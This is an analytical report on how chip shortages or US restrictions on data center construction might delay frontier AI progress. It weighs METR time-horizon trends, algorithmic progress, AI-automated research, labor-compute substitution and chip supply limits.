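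Frontier progress has sped up, but Juniewicz and You estimate that growth in the supply of chips slowed after 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's compute grew faster, fourfold a year through 2025, but under the Whitfill formula that would give a doubling time of about seven months, not the latest 3.6 months. R&D compute would have to grow almost 14-fold a year to explain the latest pace by itself. Li estimated that even the world's capacity to run AI agents grew only 4.6-fold in a year.

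As a result, the paper's forecasts are already out of date. If the old seven-month doubling trend had continued from GPT-5's horizon, AI would have reached a one-week horizon around the start of 2028, but it apparently did so in 2026. The version with falling elasticity looks especially weak, since it put that milestone in the mid-2030s under OpenAI's spending plans. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach one month in the summer of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plans begins, so by the paper's own logic the slowdown wouldn't delay that milestone.

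### Is the speed-up real?

The time horizons of the newest models are hard to measure. Before the November update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Cotra put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's larger task set from January 2026 had 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The November set has much longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

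The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that scales every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. However, METR may have recruited stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and testing that would take data that METR hasn't published.

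Time horizons may also be an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens the case for a power law, and an elasticity measured in the easy range would be too high for longer tasks. But it doesn't explain why growth has been faster since the start of 2025. The best models already had horizons of about 45 minutes by then, judging from GPT-5's result and that year's doubling time, so the faster growth happened on the harder part of the scale.

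Other measures mostly agree. Epoch AI fitted trends to three capability measures in several ways. The best fit had a separate trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and it was two to three times as steep as the trend for other models. But a fourth measure, built from a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

The strongest objection comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which used data that OpenAI and Google published about the tasks their employees give to AI. At 80% reliability, horizons on this work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extending METR's trend gives estimates 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied. Four months is a short period, and employees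 may give AI harder jobs as it improves, which would hold the measured horizon down. Still, the speed-up may be concentrated in tasks with checkable answers, and progress on messier work may be closer to the old pace.

### What the break implies for a slowdown

Under the formula, compute growing three- or fourfold a year accounts for about half of the recent growth in time horizons. A US slowdown would matter more if the other half also depends on compute.

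If AI is instead improving faster because researchers have found better methods that need no extra chips, halving compute growth would slow progress by only 14 to 27%, depending on how fast compute was growing and whether the formula includes researchers. A ten-month lag in compute would then delay capability by three to five months, rather than the roughly eight calculated above.

However, most of the proposed explanations involve more compute. Epoch AI notes that the steeper trend began around when developers started spending far more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Developers also began letting models use more compute to answer each question. A company can increase its reinforcement learning spending tenfold in a year only while that spending is a small part of its budget. If this rapid growth caused the speed-up,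 progress should slow toward the growth rate of total compute, and a chip shortage would make that happen sooner.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, growth on an index combining many benchmarks rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The estimate includes Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the earlier trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that an unusually large increase in training compute could have caused a jump like this, and that the company might not be able to sustain it.

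In a study of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had METR redact much of the strongest evidence. AI systems that do research also need chips, so their contribution would shrink in a shortage unless developers diverted chips from other uses.

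A lag of eight months therefore seems a better starting point than three to five months, although the speed-up has made it less certain. The shorter lag is right only if the recent gains came from ideas that need little compute, and each of these explanations involves a lot of compute.

### One company's compute is not a country's

Whitfill and colleagues' formula describes a single company's R&D compute, so applying it to a country requires more assumptions. OpenAI's compute has grown faster than the world's, so even a precise estimate of lost US capacity wouldn't show how much compute OpenAI would lose.

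The formula also assumes that OpenAI's methods come from its own experiments. But researchers change jobs and read one another's papers, so if only one company were short of chips, it could still learn from better-supplied rivals and would lose less than the formula implies. The formula should fit a cut across the United States better, because the five leading developers are all American or part of American companies, and their experiments would shrink together.

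Finally, the leading developer sets the frontier, and a construction slowdown wouldn't affect all developers equally. One might have finished its largest campus before the restrictions began, while another was still waiting for permits. If the company with the most computing power took the lead, the global frontier would be delayed less than the average developer.

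## Could better algorithms and automated research make up for missing chips?

A developer short of chips can look for methods that need less compute. In the proportional model, halving the compute needed has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. AI systems now do a growing share of the search for more efficient methods. If methods improved fast enough, a US slowdown would delay frontier AI less than one would expect from the number of missing chips.

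Developers would have improved their methods even without a chip shortage, so those expected gains can't make up for missing chips. Better methods shorten the delay only if developers find them sooner than they would have with all their planned chips. Finding them also takes chips, so a shortage could slow that research.

### How fast methods improve

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main estimates of algorithmic progress. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, fell by a factor of three each year. The 3.5-fold figure from Whitfill and colleagues covers every stage of development, as does Ho's newest estimate, from February 2026, of tenfold a year.

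The pace looks slower over a longer period. The training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Researchers infer this progress by estimating how much capability the extra compute would have added on its own and crediting the rest of the improvement to methods, so any error in the compute estimate carries over into the result. Public data on training compute has been limited since 2024, which makes the tenfold figure the least certain.

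These rates give a best-case estimate of the delay, which assumes that new methods still arrive on schedule. Suppose a slowdown delays compute by ten months. If compute and methods both improve threefold a year, each accounts for half of progress, and capability arrives five months late. If methods instead improve tenfold a year, compute accounts for only about a third of progress, and capability arrives a little over three months late.

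### Methods that need large models

A chip shortage would probably delay some new methods, because finding them takes most of a developer's research compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, counting as an experiment any training that didn't directly shape a public model. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar shares for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

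A developer with a large budget for experiments may not need each experiment to be large, because it could test ideas on small models and apply the best ones to large models. But 2025 work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that this approach has limits. They found that pretraining methods had improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. Over three years, that is a gain of about 3.4-fold for small models and nearly 16-fold for the largest. Many of the best new methods apparently help only large models.

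In that case, a developer that can't afford a larger model also gets less from its new methods. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

T is training compute, A is the quality of the methods, and "min" takes the smaller of the two. The usual formula multiplies A by T, so a better method always helps. In the min formula, a better method helps only if the developer has enough compute to use it, and if compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too. A ten-month lag in compute would then delay capability by the full ten months, twice the best case above. The truth probably lies between the two formulas.

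The pattern Gundlach found may also have arisen because developers expected to have far more compute each year, so they had little reason to look for methods that suited smaller models. A long shortage would give them a reason to look, and they might find new methods. The efficiency gains of Chinese developers are the closest thing to a test of this idea.

### The ideas equation and the software loop

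The equation for algorithmic progress in the proportional model comes from one that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995, with research labor in place of experimental compute:

**new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β)**

L is research labor, and A is the stock of ideas already found. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because some of them duplicate one another's work. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, so growth slows if the number of researchers stays fixed. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more researchers to maintain the same rate of growth, and past data on software and AI fit this pattern as well.

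The software feedback loop changes the picture, because better methods produce more capable AI, which in turn finds better methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for progress to keep speeding up with no added chips or staff. They multiply three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

- The return to research is how fast methods improve relative to research effort. Both have grown about threefold a year, so this number is about 1.
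- The response of capability to methods is about 6.5 when they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. At that rate, a tenfold improvement in methods adds about 15 points.
- The response of research effort to capability is the percentage by which one more index point raises research output. Nobody has measured it well.

Given the first two numbers, the loop sustains itself if each point adds at least 15% to research output. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely an overestimate.

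A loop at 9% per point has a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is self-sustaining. It would still eventually more than double the effect of any lasting increase or cut in research inputs on the level of methods.

Developers use chips in this loop to train models, run experiments and run the AI systems that do research. The third use is growing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. But a better model can partly make up for running fewer copies. Estimates from 2023 imply that improving the model by one index point has the same effect as adding 16% to 35% more chips to run AI researchers. A developer that lost 18% of those chips would be set back about as much as if its model were one point worse.

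*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology on the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In the paper, efficiency is the amount of AI research a developer gets from each unit of compute, while capability reduces the share of research tasks only humans can do. Efficiency gains would directly offset a chip shortage. But the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it describes the case in which a chip cut would slow the loop least.

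AI also helps with some parts of the work more than others, so a burst of progress could be temporary. AI agents do best where a computer can easily check the result, such as in making a model run faster on the same chips. Developers would want these gains in a shortage. But if the low-level code that runs on a chip already reaches 50% of its possible speed, AI research can at most double that speed. Similarly, if two steps each use half of the compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls only by half.

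### Can researchers replace chips?

Whether more AI researchers could make up for fewer chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. This is the percentage by which developers would raise the ratio of labor to compute if compute became 1% more expensive relative to labor. If the elasticity is high, researchers can easily do without some compute, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is zero, every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra chips.

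The table below shows a simple case in which labor and compute have equal weight, research output starts at 1, and AI then multiplies labor by ten.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after labor rises tenfold | Loss from halving compute before AI helps | Loss from halving compute after labor rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 27% | 14% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 29% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 33% | 48% |
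| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |

The elasticity makes little difference before AI helps, unless it is close to zero, but it matters a lot once labor rises tenfold. If it is above 1, automated research makes a chip shortage less harmful. If it is below 1, chips become the scarce input, and the same cut does more damage than it would have without AI.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute using changes in their relative prices. Labor and compute were strong substitutes in their baseline model but strong complements in their second model, with an elasticity of about zero. The second model accounts for experiments near the frontier needing more compute as AI models grow. If researchers have to test ideas on AI models almost as large as the final one, having more compute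 may not let them run more tests.

Public data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had to construct their own measures of research compute and wages, and a year later they helped write the Cunningham paper, which describes the findings as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out by giving teams random amounts of labor and compute, or more cheaply by asking managers how much they would gain from doubling each.

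An elasticity of exactly zero seems too pessimistic. As methods improve, the same chips can run more tests of a given quality. Better judgment also saves compute, because researchers run fewer of the wrong experiments, and AI's research judgment is improving. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. A developer could also respond to a shortage by training smaller frontier models. Frontier-scale tests would then need less compute, but the models would be less capable.

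Most practical calculations assume an elasticity of 1 and differ only in the weights they use. The version of the proportional model with human researchers gave compute one-third of the weight in finding methods. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses 45%. Salaries made up an estimated one-third of the cost of training frontier models, which suggests compute's weight could be as high as two-thirds. With Greenblatt's weights, halving experimental compute slows the search for methods by 27%, and restoring the original pace would take about 1.8 times as much research labor.

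### What METR found at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is METR's study of Anthropic, which found that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

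Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are handled. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz points out that including Anthropic's unreleased models raises it from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly during the study, so the finding is weak evidence about what would happen at a company that stopped receiving new chips.

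Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If each supplied half of progress before, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and compute have equal weight in improving methods, effective labor has to rise by the square of the speedup in methods, or four- to ninefold.

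Cotra thinks the true figure is now nearer ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain from the company's internal models. With Greenblatt's weights and no extra compute, a 12-fold gain in labor would raise research output about 3.9-fold. That is no more than the fourfold gain Cunningham and colleagues used, so the loop would still have been below the self-sustaining level on average since early 2025. The latest models may be adding more per point, however.

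Self-reported gains may be unreliable. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that the real gain in labor was about 1.55-fold, and that a true fourfold gain would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt expected overall progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. The METR result suggests that this forecast was too low and that the gain in labor had grown a lot by the fall.

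Some of the speed-up credited to AI may be due to chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. With Greenblatt's weights, making methods improve 2.5 times as fast would take a more than fivefold increase in labor alone, or a 2.5-fold increase in both labor and compute. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the growth in compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

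METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but Tadepalli's point is about compute for experiments. He argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, and public data doesn't show whether Anthropic did it. If he is right, a chip shortage would directly remove much of the speed-up.

Forecasters had not expected a large acceleration so soon. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) reported a survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction on other subjects. They estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed over some two-year period before 2029, compared with 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought any acceleration was more likely to come from better methods after pretraining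 than from faster growth in chips.

### What a cut does to research that is speeding up

If AI is speeding up its own development, losing chips early might seem to cause a delay that grows without limit. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, provides an equation that can test this. The paper is about international agreements to pause AI, but the equation describes how any lab's progress depends on its chips:

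**pace of capability = research productivity × √(research compute)**

Because the pace depends on the square root of research compute, quadrupling that compute only doubles the pace. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so its contribution to the pace doubles every year. Research productivity rises tenfold as AI advances from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in every field. At full speed, that advance takes 18 months, with the second half taking only three. Gan assumed the square root and took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

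Suppose the lab's research compute runs at half of plan from the first day. Because compute doubles every six months, this puts it six months behind. Research starts out 29% slower, and the equation has the lab finishing about four months late. If the advance took 36 months at full speed, a case Gan also considers, the delay would be a little over five months. The delay would approach six months as the process got longer, but it would never exceed six.

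The limit holds far beyond this model. If compute follows its planned path six months late, a lab can do at least as well as carrying out its planned research six months late, because at each stage it would have the planned compute and methods at least as good as planned. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) proves a version of this for a lab that pauses its research and then restarts. The lab reaches every milestone late by exactly the length of the pause, as long as it gives its research the planned amount of compute at each stage.

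The software loop therefore doesn't turn a constant lag in compute into a longer lag in capability. It does make each month of lag matter more, because AI changes more in a month when progress is fast. In Gan's equation, a stronger loop can even shorten the delay, because it brings each milestone closer and leaves less time for the effects of a slowdown to build up.

The elasticity of substitution, or how easily AI labor can replace experiments, determines how close the delay comes to the limit. If AI labor replaces experiments easily, a lab can keep finding methods nearly on schedule, and a ten-month lag in compute would delay capability by about five months, as in the best case above. If it can't replace them, or if the best methods work only in large models, the delay approaches ten months. The proportional model's estimate of eight months falls between these, and METR's study of Anthropic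 gives no strong reason to change it.

A cut that deepens every year delays progress much more. In Gan's model, if research compute stopped growing at the start, an advance that would otherwise take 18 months would take almost 32. A 36-month advance would take about ten years, because it relies far more on chips that hadn't been built when the freeze began. If compute grew at half its planned rate, the 18-month advance would take about four and a half months longer.

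Restarting after a construction freeze is also harder than restarting after a pause in research. During a research pause, a lab keeps adding chips. In Gan's model, a lab that started its research a year late would have four times as much compute, so it could do the planned research with an eighth of its compute instead of half. After a year without new data centers, it would not have that extra compute.

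### The investment loop

Compute also depends on money, and more capable AI earns more of it. Developers spend the revenue on chips, and the chips produce better AI. Frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd. (His figures leave out Google's Gemini.)

A chip shortage reduces a developer's revenue in two ways. The developer serves fewer customers right away, and its later models earn less because they are less capable than planned. It then has less to spend on the next round of chips. The limit on the software loop doesn't apply to this loop, because the lag in compute itself can grow.

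For example, suppose blocked sites reduce compute by 10% every year, and each percentage point of lost compute reduces revenue enough to remove another half point the following year. The shortfall would be 10% in the first year, 15% in the second and 17.5% in the third, and would settle at 20%. If compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, the lag would double from about one and a half months to three. If each lost point instead removed a full point or more the next year, the shortfall would keep growing for as long as the cut lasted.

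The strength of this loop depends mostly on investors. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside money, which depends more on expectations than on current revenue. If investors expect a one-year delay, they may keep paying for chips, and a developer would then lose little beyond the blocked capacity. But they could withdraw funding long before revenue falls if they expect the restrictions to last.

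While a limit on sites binds, a developer whose revenue doubles also can't turn all of it into new US compute, so the investment loop stops adding to growth there. The loss in the reference cuts is measured against the planned path, which assumes that the loop continues. If AI revenue grows faster than forecasters expected, as it did in 2026, developers will want more sites than planned, and a fixed number of permits will fall further short each year.

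## Which is scarcer, chips or places to run them?

An AI chip adds to the world's compute only once someone installs it in a building with power and cooling. The compute added in a year is therefore limited by whichever is scarcer, new chips or powered sites ready for them. A calculator from a Stanford course applies the same rule to chips, memory, energy and networking, with the caveat that these inputs aren't fully independent.

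If chips are scarcer, some sites have spare room, so chips meant for a blocked US site go to another site and the world loses little computing power. If sites are scarcer, those chips sit in storage or factories never make them.

Suppose the world is on course to install 100 units of compute in a year, and 72% of the sites are in the United States. Chips are scarcer if factories make 100 units and there are sites for 120, while sites are scarcer if factories make 120 units and there are sites for 100.

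| Share of planned US sites blocked | World loss if chips are scarcer | World loss if sites are scarcer |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0 | 4 |
| 50% | 23 | 36 |
| 100% | 66 | 72 |

When chips are scarcer than sites, with 100 units of chips and room for 120, blocking half of the US sites removes room for 43 units. That leaves room for 77, so 23 units of chips have nowhere to run. The spare sites fully offset the smallest cut and partly offset the middle one, but they make little difference if all US construction stops.

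The last column matches the formula for lost compute with zero leakage, because the formula assumes every blocked site would have been full. If some sites would have been empty anyway, a law that blocks 6% of sites cuts US additions by less than 6%.

### What limits the supply of chips

An AI chip requires three inputs that are hard to make. The first is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic. The second is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory made almost entirely by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The third is advanced packaging, which joins the logic and memory into a finished chip. Nearly all leading AI chips use a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS.

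Epoch AI also estimates how much of each input the industry uses, because counts of finished chips don't show which input limits production (*AI chip components documentation*). In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits that year. Logic was easier to get because AI companies could take over production lines that had been making chips for phones and computers.

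TSMC has expanded packaging quickly. Analysts measure capacity in wafers, silicon discs that each hold many chips. The estimates Epoch AI uses put CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. TSMC was due to reach about 130,000 by the end of 2026 and plans 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

Memory is slower to expand. All three suppliers had sold their 2026 output in advance, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of customer demand. Samsung planned to expand its capacity by nearly 50% by the end of 2026, but it has only about a fifth of the market, so the expansion would raise world supply by about 10%. SK Hynix and Micron are building new factories that won't reach mass production before 2027.

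Logic chip production may be the next limit. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometer process, which makes the newest AI chips, was three times what the company could supply. SemiAnalysis expected AI chips to use about 60% of 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which would leave few phone chips to displace. TSMC can convert older production lines to 3-nanometer, since 85 to 90% of the tools are the same, but many of those lines already make AI chips. Further growth would then require new factories, which take years to build.

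| What has to expand | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Packaging, waiting for equipment | 7–9 months |
| Data center | 1–2 years |
| Very large data center | 1–3 years |
| Large power plant | 2–3 years |
| Chip factory, major upgrade | about 2 years |
| New leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

The packaging figure comes from *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), and the others are Epoch AI estimates. Without new restrictions, chip factories take longer to build than the data centers that would use their chips.

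### When one buyer's loss is another's gain

IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, gives a test for whether chips made for one country reduce the supply to another. The question arose because the US government had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, on condition that American customers didn't lose out. The study says that they lose out if three things are true:

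- Chips for the two countries use at least one of the same manufacturing inputs.
- That input is in short supply.
- Manufacturers would otherwise have used it to make chips for American customers.

The study judged that all three very likely held in 2026. It estimated that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's more powerful B200s, because both chips use the same memory, with six stacks in each H200 and eight in each B200.

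If an American company cancels an order because it has no site, the memory and packaging it gives up can go into chips for someone else. Something like this happened in March 2026, when Nvidia paused H200 production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. It reportedly used the capacity for its next-generation Vera Rubin chips to meet American demand. Nvidia could do that quickly because it was moving capacity between its own products. IFP expects shifts between companies to take longer, since TSMC and the memory makers plan their allocations well in advance.

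The third condition, that another customer wants the chips and has somewhere to put them, is the one most likely to fail in a slowdown. Other buyers probably have room if one state blocks a few campuses, but most of the world's large buyers would run out of room at the same time if the whole country stopped building.

### What was holding back compute in late 2026

Evidence from chip factories points to a shortage of chips. In July, TSMC's chief executive called packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that packaging and TSMC's two most advanced processes were all still in short supply. TSMC was also considering raising its packaging prices by 20%, according to *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware).

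Nvidia's customers have ordered years ahead. In October 2025 the company reported about $500 billion in expected orders for its two newest generations of chips through 2026. By March 2026 its chief executive expected at least $1 trillion through 2027 and still thought Nvidia would fall short of demand. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that large cloud companies put Vera Rubin chips into use in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. They could hardly have done so without powered buildings ready.

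Owners are also keeping old chips running. In February 2026, Nvidia executives said much of its six-year-old Ampere generation was sold out in the cloud. The newer B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the main Ampere chip. If power were the tightest limit everywhere, owners would have a strong reason to remove the old chips and use the electricity for new ones.

Other evidence points to a shortage of sites. Microsoft's finance chief said the company invested less than expected in the third quarter of 2026 partly because other companies delivered capacity late (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). A year earlier, Microsoft said that its main bottleneck was space and power, and that it might have chips in stock with no finished building to put them in. In Santa Clara, California, two developers had data centers that might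 stand empty for years because the local utility couldn't supply them with power (Gittelsohn and Ma 2025, *Data centers in Nvidia’s hometown stand empty awaiting power*).

Electrical equipment is part of the problem. TechRadar reports that Western countries want to rely less on cheap Chinese equipment, but American factories are struggling to expand fast enough to replace it. Developers who build their own power plants also face a wait, since large US plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

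Chip rental prices, a popular indicator, don't show whether chips or places to run them are scarcer. A renter pays for a chip, a building and electricity together, so a shortage of any of them would raise the price. The prices do show strong demand for installed compute. On November 28, 2026, a B200 cost $9.52 an hour, up 4.7% in a week, while the newer B300 cost $10.85, down 5.7% (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). The H100, a 2022 chip, still rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, and providers were advertising it at $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

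Chips can sit in storage for reasons other than a shortage of data centers. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025 because buyers preferred its newer Blackwell chips, and customers were waiting for 3.6 million of those. Some chips are also always in transit from the factory to the rack. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) notes this when estimating how many chips Amazon had bought for a campus in Indiana.

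Chips were probably a little scarcer than sites worldwide in late 2026, though some American companies were shorter of sites. The gap can't stay large for long, because companies order chips for buildings they expect to finish. So the actual margin of spare sites is probably well below the 20% in the example above. It might absorb a cut as small as the mild one, but not the half cut.

Chips could become even scarcer relative to data centers by 2028, when new state restrictions would start to have their full effect. SemiAnalysis's forecasts imply that US data center additions will rise by about 64% from 2027 to 2028. TSMC's packaging capacity would rise by at most 30%, from the 200,000 wafers a month that Chen reports for 2027 to the 260,000 planned for 2028. To fill the new sites, the chips from each wafer would have to draw about 26% more power. Higher-power chips or other packaging companies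 could close this gap, and Chen's 2027 figure is market talk.

### If chips did pile up

A sudden US construction ban would affect chip factories in stages. Factories make a chip's logic die about 16 weeks before the chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before, according to Epoch AI. About four months of output would therefore be in production when the ban began.

Nvidia would have strong reasons to find other buyers before cutting its own orders. Its supply agreements run through the end of the decade, and its commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion in the fall (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

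Chips in storage lose value quickly. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. A year in a warehouse would use up about a quarter of that time.

Lower chip orders would do more lasting damage. TSMC and the memory companies would delay new equipment and factories, and a major factory upgrade takes about two years. If Congress then lifted the ban, developers could have sites again but too few chips to fill them, so a two-year construction halt could hold compute down for more than two years.

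### Putting newer chips in old buildings

A company that can't open a new data center can still replace the chips in its existing ones. New chips do more work per watt, so a fixed supply of electricity can run more compute every year.

Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves roughly 40% a year, but also that it doubles about every 2.7 years, which works out to only 29% a year. The B200's threefold advantage over the main 2020 chip implies about 32%. A range of about 30 to 40% covers all three estimates.

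That is far below the 2.5-fold annual growth in compute sold, so replacement can make up only part of a freeze. To see how much, suppose US additions had grown 2.5-fold every year and efficiency had improved 30% a year. Chips more than two years old would then use 27% of the electricity and provide 16% of the compute. Now suppose a ban stops all new sites for a year, and owners replace every one of those older chips with new ones:

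- US compute rises by about 28%, compared with 150% under the original plan.
- Replacement therefore recovers about 19% of the planned additions.
- If efficiency improves 40% a year instead, compute rises by 44%, and replacement recovers about 29%.

If the United States stopped all new sites, it would lose about 70 to 80% of its planned compute additions in the first year and recover the rest. The share recovered would shrink each year after that, because planned compute grows much faster than efficiency.

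Replacing old chips might offset most of a mild cut. In the 30% version of the example, the chips from the blocked sites would need electricity equal to 5.5% of what existing data centers use. In those data centers, chips more than four years old use about 7% of the electricity and provide less than 3% of the compute. Removing most of them would make room for all the blocked chips, leaving the US a little over 1% short of its planned additions instead of 6%.

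These figures probably overstate the gain from replacing old chips. Compute grew faster than 2.5-fold a year before 2024, so old chips make up less of the total than the example assumes. Owners already replace some of them, so the plan includes part of the gain. Older buildings may also lack the liquid cooling that the newest chips need. But companies that mainly run AI agents might gain more from each replacement, because capacity for that work has grown faster than 8-bit compute.

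All of this depends on the law allowing replacement. State and local pauses mostly apply to new construction, so replacement would usually remain possible. The Moratorium Act's ban on "upgrading" could prevent it, which would bring the loss back to 100%.

### Longer waits, with or without a ban

Epoch AI argued, using figures from mid-2025, that compute growth might slow even if governments did nothing. Investors don't know how much a far larger AI system will earn, so they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They are more likely to fund a roughly tenfold expansion, see what the new systems earn, and then decide on the next step.

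Each expansion in compute also takes longer than the last. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Larger expansions need new data centers, then power plants, and eventually new chip factories. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer waits would delay that to around 2035.

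Epoch AI acknowledges that waits can shrink, as when Elon Musk's xAI built the first Colossus data center in 122 days. It thinks each tenfold increase might add only four months to the wait. It also notes that developers could keep training runs growing for another year or two by giving them a larger share of their compute.

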